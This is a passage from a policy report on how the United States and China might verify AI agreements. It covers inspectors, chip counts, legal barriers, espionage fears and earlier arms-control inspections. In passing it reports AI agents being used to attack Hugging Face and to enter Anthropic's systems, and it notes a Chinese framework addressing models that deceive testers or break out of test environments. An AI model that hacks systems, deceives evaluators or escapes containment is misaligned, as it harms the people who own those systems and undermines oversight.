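*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) uses the term "demonstrable control" for a state's ability to limit what a monitoring tool collects and to prove that it has done so. A host state has little such control over a human inspector. It can choose the route and confiscate the notes, but it cannot find out what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is easier to control because the host can choose where it points and how sharp the picture is.

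To meet Daley's standard, the technical office would have to specify what each method could reveal, including when a rival repeats the same question many times or combines the answers with satellite images and hiring data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this can be done for a whole inspection system facing a determined state. Devices might eventually help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes sealed-off data centers that would release only minimal statements of compliance.

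Filtering also cannot protect a secret that inspectors need as evidence. They can check a training run without learning the customers' names, but they cannot confirm the number of chips at a site without learning that number. A government that wants to hide it could at most ask for a less precise answer, such as whether the number is below a limit.

### When better monitoring helps

The same invented numbers show why better monitoring can make a deal either possible or impossible. Each row below gives the lowest level of access that would satisfy the inspecting state.

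| Change | Level needed | Detection | Cost to the host | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 85% | 7 | No |
| Filtering | 3 | 85% | 5 | Yes |
| Outside monitoring catches half of all violations | 2 | 80% | 3 | Yes |
| Filtering, then more powerful analysis software | 3 | 92% | 8 | No |

Outside monitoring helps because it provides more evidence without giving inspectors more access. At the second level inspectors miss 40% of violations, and if satellites and intelligence catch half of those, only 20% escape. The host has nothing new to fear, since its rival would be watching anyway. The 20% figure assumes that the two methods fail independently, but a government that hides a data center well enough to escape satellites may also keep inspectors away from it.

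The last row shows a hypothetical case in which new software raises detection at the third level from 85% to 92%, but also lets the inspecting state infer more from the logs, which raises the harm to the host from 5 to 8. At the second level, detection rises only to 72%, still short of the standard, so the two sides can no longer agree even though the inspectors detect more. If the software had raised detection at the second level to 82% while keeping the harm below 6, they could have agreed on that less intrusive inspection. A more accurate tool therefore makes agreement easier when it lets inspectors work with less access, or when the host can limit what else the tool reveals.

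Vaynman judged in 2021 that AI would make agreements less likely overall. AI would improve a state's own intelligence gathering, but a host could not tell what its rival's software might extract from an inspection, and governments could use AI to fake evidence. Vaynman doubted the intelligence benefits partly because the AI of the time failed in unpredictable ways. Today's systems are far better at analysis, which makes outside monitoring more useful but also gives hosts more reason to worry about what an inspection could reveal.

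### A side that expects to win

Better monitoring and filtering can help only if both governments want a deal. Daley's warning system depends on neither government expecting a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If the leading government did expect that, it would have no reason to accept monitoring, because early warning would only give its rival time to catch up or interfere. The government that was behind might welcome the same arrangement. In the example, the leader would gain nothing from the deal or end up worse off, so it would reject even the first level of access.

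This differs from Coe and Vaynman's result that a deal is always possible without the trade-off, because in their model the rival gives the host better terms for giving up its weapons, while Daley's agreement offers only warning. In principle, a leader might give up an expected monopoly in return for large enough concessions on trade or security. But it would have to trust its rival to be able to make those concessions and to keep honoring them, which would be hard if it expects AI to decide the whole contest.

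The expectation can prevent a deal even if it is wrong. Qian's contacts in Washington could not say how large a lead over China would be enough, and they may not have decided whether they expect a temporary lead or a permanent one.

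## Why does the United States resist Chinese inspectors?

The Trump administration expects to win the contest over AI. In May 2026 Trump canceled the signing of an executive order on AI because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the country was ahead of China and that he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead", Newsday reported. By September his line was "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*. Bessent said of a possible Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", a remark quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

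A government that sees the contest this way has little reason to negotiate limits, so it seldom has to explain why it would object to inspectors. A president who wanted a deal would still face several objections, some much better than others.

### Stolen weights and methods

The most obvious fear is that an inspector would help China steal a model or the methods for making one. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, it would have fuller access to the leading models than the US government does.

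Several events in 2026 heightened this fear. On 8 November the board of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned four days later. The reports concern his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company that bought many Nvidia chips. According to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after affair with alleged Chinese spy* (Myers and Moran, 2026), her alleged task was to gather intelligence on him and on American AI chips, and to encourage Nvidia to make its best chips available to China.

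No investigation has publicly established any of this. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, and that intelligence officials disagreed about the strength of the evidence. China denies the allegation. Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal* reports that the board said it had no reason to believe the affair had compromised Nvidia's secrets or national security, and that the company has not given a reason for the resignation. Even if the allegation is true, the reported targets were chips and export policy, not model weights.

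In October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and no court has determined whether the engineer planted the device or, if so, for whom.

Two of the year's best-known intrusions were not Chinese operations. In the first, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives that attack as one of two reasons for slowing AI development. The second intrusion was at Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, which develops the Claude models. The security startup Cathedral said in October that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said it had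 not exposed model weights, according to eSecurity Planet.

Of these cases, only the Nvidia affair has come with a reported allegation against Chinese intelligence, but it has changed the politics. The American ambassador in Beijing called it a reminder to "stay diligent", and House Democrats called for tighter limits on chip exports. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned of renewed anti-China feeling in Washington.

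The best counterargument is that none of these episodes required an inspector. An intelligence service that can recruit an insider or break into a network has little need to steal through an accredited official whom escorts watch all day. This argument is strong for a chip count, where visitors never touch a storage device, but weak for code review, where the inspector's job is to read the company's methods. Inspection would also add to existing spying, since a hacker could use what an inspector had noticed about a building's network.

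### Military and intelligence customers

American cloud companies also work for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, covering every level of classification. The companies keep secret and top-secret work in separate facilities with no connection to the public internet, so an inspector would not come across it by accident. But the military also uses commercial AI models, and a rival who learned the weaknesses of the public version would know something about the military version.

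One recent case suggests how the Pentagon would react to Chinese inspectors. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances supervised the engineers but often lacked the skill to judge what their commands did. Microsoft ended the practice within days, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that China would have no further involvement in the department's cloud services. A Chinese official would be much harder for the Pentagon to accept than these engineers, who worked for an American company and never entered the data centers.

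The case also weakens the usual argument that escorts would keep inspectors away from secrets, because escorts can do that only if they understand what the inspectors are looking at. Physical separation is a better answer. If companies trained large models at sites with no military customers, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, inspectors could visit those sites and stay out of the rest. The armed forces would lose some flexibility, since they also want the newest chips, and China would suspect that any forbidden training had moved to the sites its inspectors could not enter.

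### Private property and American law

Companies own most of the large American AI data centers, and the Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a federal workplace-safety inspector needed a warrant to enter a business without the owner's consent. A treaty cannot override the Constitution, so an American promise to admit foreign inspectors does not by itself give them the right to enter a company's data center.

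Congress has dealt with this problem before. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, it attached 28 conditions. If an owner refuses entry, the government must get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection. For a challenge inspection it needs a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause. Another condition keeps samples collected in the United States from going to foreign laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 added further protections:

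- An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, but nobody from the federal environmental or workplace-safety agencies may do so, presumably to stop a foreign inspection from turning into a domestic one.
- The President can object to an individual inspector who would pose a risk to national security or to the country's "economic well-being".
- An owner can sue the federal government over property that an inspector takes.
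- The President can refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

The rules for nuclear inspectors are similar. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the United States, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, to admit IAEA inspectors. The United States admits them voluntarily and can exclude activities of direct national security significance. A 2006 law implementing an expanded agreement with the agency requires American officials to accompany the inspectors at all times. It also bars inspectors who are nationals of countries that Washington lists as sponsors of terrorism, a list that does not include China.

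American law would make Chinese inspection slow and conditional, but would not rule it out. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors were stationed for years at the gates of a privately owned rocket-motor plant in Utah.

Applying the US rules for chemical weapons inspections to data centers would cause problems. If a company refused a challenge inspection, an American judge might have to find probable cause, based on evidence from Beijing, before the inspection could go ahead. The president's power to veto inspections is a worse problem, because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows no such refusal. China could write the same veto into its own law and keep Americans out of the sites they most wanted to see.

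Compensation could also be expensive. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. A leaked chemical process might cost its owner millions of dollars, while the weights of a leading AI model could be worth billions. Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should carry that risk.

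The Senate is another obstacle. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. That takes 67 votes if every senator is present. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, so at least 11 Republicans would have to agree. An agreement on data centers could instead be an executive agreement approved by a joint resolution of Congress, as SALT I's limits on offensive missiles were, with an ordinary law to give inspectors access. The law would probably need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and a president who had negotiated the deal would have no reason to veto it.

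### Washington barely inspects these sites itself

The United States once had the beginnings of a domestic declaration system. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, their safety test results and their measures to protect model weights. They also had to report the location and computing power of their largest clusters. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

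Under the voluntary order that Trump eventually signed in June 2026, companies may submit their most powerful models for federal review up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The White House finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported, but kept it private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found that smaller developers were unhappy about this. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

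No federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the Spanish version of a Project Syndicate essay by Lee and Hedlin. Some states have passed reporting laws, but the federal bills have stalled. The main federal testing body, the Commerce Department's CAISI, has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, so CAISI has roughly $250,000 for each American model.

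On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of all of this. The Standard (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution".

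Trump's "super intelligence" accord with AI companies is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no government auditor and sets no common testing method. Lee and Hedlin add that it does not require companies to report anything to regulators. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". None of the accord's four parts gives federal officials access to data centers.

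The Commerce Department cannot demand records from AI data centers, so members of Congress would have the awkward task of explaining why a Chinese official could. Inspection would also be difficult in practice, because federal escorts would need to know the sites well enough to tell a fair request from an attempt to obtain secrets, and few officials have had the chance to learn about them.

It is also probably the easiest objection to remove. Congress wrote the domestic rules for chemical inspections because a treaty required them, and it could do so again. A House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, already has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. Wiblin suggests putting money for CAISSI into a bill the President can hardly veto, such as the annual defense bill. Congress could also make company staff answer questions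 under oath. One question Wiblin proposes is which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training now and with how much compute. A declaration to China would have to contain roughly the same information.

Some companies are letting outsiders in without waiting for a law. In his first essay, Amodei commits Anthropic to giving evaluators from groups such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, employee-like access so they can check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Amodei compares them to the examiners who sit inside banks, but The New Indian Express points out that bank examiners work for the regulator. Anthropic invites its evaluators and keeps a narrow power to redact. That may be good enough for customers, but Beijing would have little reason to rely on a report from evaluators chosen by the company they inspect.

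### Would China cheat, and could anyone tell?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wants the United States and China to talk about AI but not to sign anything. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* bases this advice on the failure of two earlier treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships, but Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely, while the other powers had planned their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built a huge weapons program. R Street sees both dangers in AI. It argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters in a model does not track its ability, and that a compliant research program looks just like a cheating one.

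The history is less damning than R Street suggests. Japan left the naval treaty by giving the required two years' notice in December 1934, not by cheating, and the limits ended in December 1936. The other navies were slow to respond, but inspectors could not have prevented that, and a longer notice period might have helped. The Soviet biological weapons program is a strong argument against a ban without inspection, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, but a much weaker one against an agreement that has inspectors. None of R Street's examples of defection is Chinese, though the smuggling of Nvidia chips gives Americans a more recent reason for distrust.

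Navies found tonnage worth limiting even though it never measured fighting power very well. Proposals for AI agreements mostly count chips, power and FLOP in a similar way, rather than parameters. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, which makes it hard to overlook.

R Street is more convincing about what happens inside the building, which a chip count cannot show. Whether compliance can be checked therefore depends on what the two sides promise. Inspectors could fairly easily check a cap on the number of chips at declared sites, but would find it nearly impossible to check a promise about the purpose of research.

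People who accept that today's verification methods are inadequate draw opposite conclusions. R Street wants negotiators to avoid "verifiable metrics". The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, so that they exist if a president wants them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* makes the same case by comparing the situation to the Cold War, when governments paid scientists for years to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Harris expects Trump to ask Xi for a slowdown after a deadly AI accident, and says the United States does not yet have the technology to be confident that China would comply. If Harris is right about the accident, R Street's advice would leave the president negotiating in a crisis with no tested way to check China's compliance.

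### Congress and the companies

Democrats take control of both houses in January, and their leaders want to pass an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), but this doesn't mean they want Chinese inspectors. Wiblin thinks majorities in both parties would probably support tougher export controls and action against chip smuggling, and that almost everyone in Congress would support making companies protect their model weights. Better security might eventually make inspection more acceptable, because a company that can keep out hackers has less to fear from an escorted visitor. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. A worldwide ban would need far more intrusive checks than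 any the United States and China have discussed.

Amodei has set out the most detailed position of any company leader. In his first essay, he calls for coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". He proposes four levels of agreement with China, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, testing of powerful models before release, a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve their successors, and a full pause. Amodei thinks a full pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

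Checking each of these would require very different access. Either government could test whether a rival's released model helps with biological weapons without sending inspectors abroad. To confirm that a company tested a model before release, inspectors would need to see its records or watch the test. To check the speed limit, they would have to know how much of a company's research was being done by AI, which means reading logs and probably code.

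Amodei models the speed limit on the SALT nuclear arms agreements. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count what SALT limited, but nobody outside a data center can tell whether an AI inside is training its own successor. Amodei concedes that companies might game limits on inputs such as compute. The critic seems right that nobody has yet built a tool to measure compliance with the speed limit, which is the level that matters most to Amodei's argument.

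*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomes the planned incident hotline. It calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

According to The Indian Express, Amodei thinks that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. That could happen if China came to see a deal as the best way to limit the damage from falling behind. But Qian notes that Chinese models have consistently scored below American ones on a widely used index of AI ability, and that this has done little to calm American fears of losing. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down. If so, the United States would keep postponing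 any discussion of inspectors, however large its lead became.

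## Why does China resist American inspectors?

The United States can put off the question of inspectors because it is ahead in AI. China is behind and depends partly on foreign chips, and the United States, which wants to inspect China's data centers, also restricts its supply of those chips.

### What a chip count would tell Washington

American export controls limit the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, and the US government has begun to restrict the foreign data centers they rent. To decide what to tighten next, American officials need to know how many chips China has and how it got them. Inspectors would collect much of this information while checking a declaration. If serial numbers in a Chinese data center were traced to a distributor in Southeast Asia, American officials could close that route and sanction the Chinese buyer. Inspections could also reveal the use of rented compute,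 because a declared training run too large for a developer's sites in China must have taken place partly somewhere else.

Chips made in China may be the most sensitive part. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while some private analysts expected several times as many. Serial numbers could narrow that range. If a factory numbers its chips in order from 1, and inspectors read *k* of them at random, they can estimate the total output from the highest number they see, *m*:

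total ≈ m + m/k − 1

Allied statisticians used serial numbers to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. Their estimate for August 1942 was 327 tanks. Conventional intelligence had suggested 1,550, and German records later showed 342. If Huawei numbered its chips sequentially, an inspector who read 300 serial numbers, the highest of them 598,000, would estimate that the company had made about 600,000 chips. Huawei could number future chips at random, but an inspector could still make this estimate from any sequential numbers on chips already in the racks.

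Inspectors could learn a lot from a chip count that American officials don't already know from customs records, satellites and informants, because the estimate of smuggled H100s that Scher and colleagues use has a tenfold range. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. A chip count would be such a measure unless the United States promised not to use the results for export controls and China believed the promise. Beijing might accept a count in exchange for looser controls, but the two governments left chip exports out of their September discussion of AI incidents.

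### Openness and the weaker side

Chinese writers on nuclear weapons have argued for decades that openness favors the stronger side. According to the state-run magazine Beijing Review (2012), displaying its forces helps a strong country deter others but makes a weak one more vulnerable. Openness could even bring on a nuclear attack by removing the uncertainty that helps keep a crisis stable, according to a discussion of China's nuclear options from Harvard's Belfer Center.

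The arithmetic supports them, because revealing the same information endangers a small arsenal more than a large one. Suppose a country has 20 missiles and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If inspections help the attacker find the missiles and raise its chance against each one to 99%, the chance of destroying all 20 rises to 82%. If a country with 1,000 missiles revealed just as much, the attacker's chance of destroying all of them would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

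Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear expert, has argued that China's deterrent long relied on this uncertainty. The official position has changed little. In November 2025 the State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the country's first white paper on arms control in 20 years. It says nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks more detailed disclosure was never likely.

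Only part of this argument applies to AI. A nuclear deterrent can work if a few missiles survive, but a few surviving chips would not do much for a country's AI industry, and the largest data centers are hard to hide. The fear of exposing weakness, which the British Admiralty also had between the wars, does apply. If American inspectors found Chinese developers short of working chips, Washington would learn that its controls were effective and would have a reason to keep them.

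It is also unclear when China would consider itself strong enough to be open. Its nuclear stockpile nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025, to about 600 warheads, yet the government stopped reporting its civilian plutonium to the IAEA after 2017. The American stockpile is still about six times as large, so Chinese strategists can argue that China remains the weaker side. But secrecy may also have become a habit that would continue even if the two stockpiles were equal.

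### Sovereignty and the law

From 1844 to 1943, Americans in China answered to American courts rather than Chinese ones. Chinese schools teach this arrangement as part of a "century of humiliation". An American official enforcing a rule inside a Chinese data center would remind many people of that history.

More recently, in the summer of 1993, the United States said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks. China eventually agreed to a search in a Saudi port by Saudi and Chinese officials, with American technical advisers present. They found none of the chemicals, and the United States refused to apologize. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what would stop Washington from demanding a challenge inspection of a data center on equally poor intelligence.

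Chinese law gives officials several ways to keep foreigners out.

| Law | Relevant rule | Effect on an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021) | Nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval | A company could not hand over logs to an American regulator on its own authority |
| Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | The same rule for personal information | Covers customer and staff records |
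| State secrets law (revised 2024) | Secrets can include economic and scientific matters, and agencies must follow state procedures before giving them to foreigners | Officials could classify chip numbers or a site's layout |
| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | Espionage includes obtaining unlawfully, for a foreign body, data that bear on "national security and interests" | An inspector or interviewee without official permission would risk arrest |

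Under the Data Security Law, an organization that gives data to foreign authorities without approval can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its business license in serious cases. The secrets and espionage laws may deter people more because their wording is so broad. An engineer could not easily know which answers to an inspector were safe, so staff interviews would be of little use without a written guarantee from the Chinese government.

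None of these laws prevents Beijing from admitting inspectors. The Data Security Law requires officials to handle foreign requests under China's treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Beijing has used similar discretion to let American officials inspect Chinese audit firms and some buyers of American goods. American law protects companies even from their own government, but a Chinese company would have little hope of keeping out inspectors whom Beijing had invited. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which ratifies important treaties, would be unlikely to block one that Xi wanted. Access is therefore a political decision, which Beijing could easily reverse.

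### Is safety a pretext?

Many Chinese commentators think the United States talks about AI safety to hold China back. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published by the state newspaper Global Times, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua says of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Such commentators can cite the most prominent American proposal, Amodei's September essay, which calls for a coordinated slowdown but also for tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's output). *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry called the essay "fearmongering" and that Global Times called it a "Cold War script".

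Even if there were no plot against it, China would lose one way of catching up, and regain none of the others, if it accepted a limit on training runs while the American controls stayed in place. American inspectors would be enforcing that arrangement on Chinese soil. Four days before Amodei's essay appeared, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Chinese officials would see a request to read those firms' code as the next stage of that investigation.

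China may also see less to gain from a deal, and so tolerate less intrusion, because it thinks the danger is distant. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) explains that Chinese companies have less compute and slower progress, so they think the point at which AI rapidly improves itself is still far away. Policymakers seem to agree, and worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, harm to children and social unrest.

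Sheehan and Zhuang nevertheless find more skepticism than outright rejection among Chinese researchers and policy experts. Many doubt Amodei's motives, others doubt that a slowdown is feasible, and some influential people have privately expressed interest in one. They also point out that if a proposal comes with an attack on the Communist Party, officials will always respond to the attack. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst, similarly says in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. If that is right, the same inspection plan might do better without the export controls attached, or with Chinese authors.

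### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. The American government stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow sales again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and much of the AI industry, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the chip, hidden ways for outsiders to track or control it. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

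American lawmakers had indeed introduced a bill in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, that would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location. Nvidia's head of security replied in August that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware, and that building them in would help hackers. A week later Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of servers with AI chips, to catch smugglers. Those trackers were not part of the chips' design, and nobody has published evidence of a back door in the H20.

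Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare helped. It had taken offense, too, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that chip sales would get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". openDemocracy describes the remark as an echo of the Opium Wars. Still, the suspicion had some basis, because American politicians were openly asking for part of what the regulator said it feared.

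The dispute matters for inspection because many proposals rely on equipment. China would suspect any seals, cameras or power meters that Americans supplied, and any function that Nvidia added to its chips to report on their use. It would suspect American software too. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that flaws in them allow American surveillance. Beijing would be very unlikely to let a similar model read a Chinese developer's code and report breaches, which is one of Scher's options.

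### Liu Chong's proposal

The most specific Chinese suggestions about AI limits in 2026 came from Liu Chong, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). The institute has ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, so its researchers' views may show what officials are willing to consider, though they are not government policy.

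Liu published the ideas days after the September summit. According to 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean retelling of a South China Morning Post report, Liu wants the two countries to begin with a common vocabulary for AI risk. They would agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which kinds of behavior count as a security incident, and when rising risk should lead developers to slow or stop training. They would not need to share core technology or model parameters, or adopt the same industrial policy. Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of their best models are closed.

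Excluding parameters and core technology would rule out the deepest inspections, in which foreigners read training code or receive copies of a model. It could still allow chip counts, power readings and summaries of logs, though Liu offered none of these. An agreed point for stopping training would give inspectors a commitment to check. But Liu thinks AI changes too fast for fixed red lines and prefers a system that adjusts as risks change. That may be good safety policy, but it would make verification harder, because an inspector can more easily compare a training run with a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP than with a standard the two governments are still revising.

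Liu came to AI from nuclear arms control. In a 2024 essay, which appears in English in Sinification's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, Liu described unofficial talks in Shanghai where American experts seemed to take "strategic stability" to mean keeping the current balance of forces. Chinese participants took it to mean that neither side could gain by striking first, a definition that would allow China to build more weapons. Liu concluded that Washington and Moscow could sign missile treaties only because they already shared a way of analyzing the problem. The 2026 proposal applies the same lesson to AI, and on that view inspectors would come late in the process.

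Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, also expects the two countries to start with risk control. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li suggests that they notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together, and warns against using safety standards as weapons.

### The inspectors China already admits

China has admitted international inspectors for decades. It joined the IAEA in 1984, and an agreement that took effect in 1989 lets the agency choose civilian nuclear sites to inspect from a list that China provides. The sites have included a uranium enrichment plant supplied by Russia, which is much more sensitive than an ordinary power station. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to bring an expanded agreement with the agency into force. But all of this is voluntary, and China decides which sites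 go on the list, can remove them, and keeps its weapons program off it.

China's obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention are stricter. It joined in 1997 and has since received hundreds of inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, many of them at commercial plants with trade secrets. It has also accepted the convention's rule on challenge inspections, although nobody has tested that promise. China also lets Japanese teams dig up and destroy chemical shells that the Imperial Army left behind in 1945, with international inspectors checking the work, but this is easy to accept because Japan is removing a danger to China.

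Beijing has bargained harder over inspections that begin with another country's suspicion. In the talks on the nuclear test ban treaty, which ended in 1996, it objected to letting countries trigger inspections with evidence from their own monitoring systems ("national technical means"), because the United States had far better satellites and sensors. It also held out for a high voting threshold, and an inspection would now need the support of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. In July 2021 it rejected a World Health Organization plan for further research into the origins of COVID-19 that included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Schaefer thinks Beijing would behave similarly after a serious AI accident, refusing access instead of sharing what happened.

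China, then, does sometimes admit foreign inspectors to sensitive sites, but this is weaker evidence that it would admit American officials to its data centers because of an American tip. The inspectors it has accepted report to an international organization under rules China helped write, and those rules have mostly covered civilian industry. China would be more likely to accept an AI agreement with the same features, but no such organization exists for AI, and the inspectors would be examining an industry in which China is trying to overtake the United States.

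### What Chinese regulators can already see

Chinese officials have much more power over AI companies than American officials do. Most new public models must be registered and pass tests before release, as Chan notes. China's 2023 rules on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) also let regulators make companies explain the source and scale of a model's training data and how its algorithms work. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that these duties apply when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. A model that a developer used only for its own research would not be covered, and a dangerous new system would probably first appear as a model of this kind.

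The newest official guidance, the third version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (September 2026), goes further. It covers models that deceive their testers, break out of test environments or improve themselves, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. But it isn't binding, and Zhao notes that it doesn't give independent evaluators a continuing right of access.

Beijing could use its existing powers to prepare a declaration and check it before foreigners arrived. An American inspector would still want independent evidence, because the Chinese regulator might be helping to hide a breach. It is also unclear which Chinese agency would take charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that neither government has a single system that combines authority over national security with the technical skill to test models.

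Beijing has not published a position on how it would verify limits on AI or whether foreigners could take part. At a conference in July 2026, Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech as a sign that China is willing to cooperate. The phrase could describe international monitoring, but it could equally describe a domestic system run by Chinese officials.

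Unofficial work has gone further. On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). It discusses how to turn AI policy goals into claims that someone can check, and compares verification methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. According to the study, some methods are more mature than others, and workable arrangements will need public authorities to be involved. The Chinese government has not said whether it agrees.

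## Would equal access treat both sides equally?

Rivals who negotiate inspections usually start from reciprocity, with the same number of visits and the same rules on each side. The United States and China would find it hard to make that fair. The United States has far more chips and better models, and China is much harder to observe from outside, so each would give up something different by allowing the same visit.

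### Hardware

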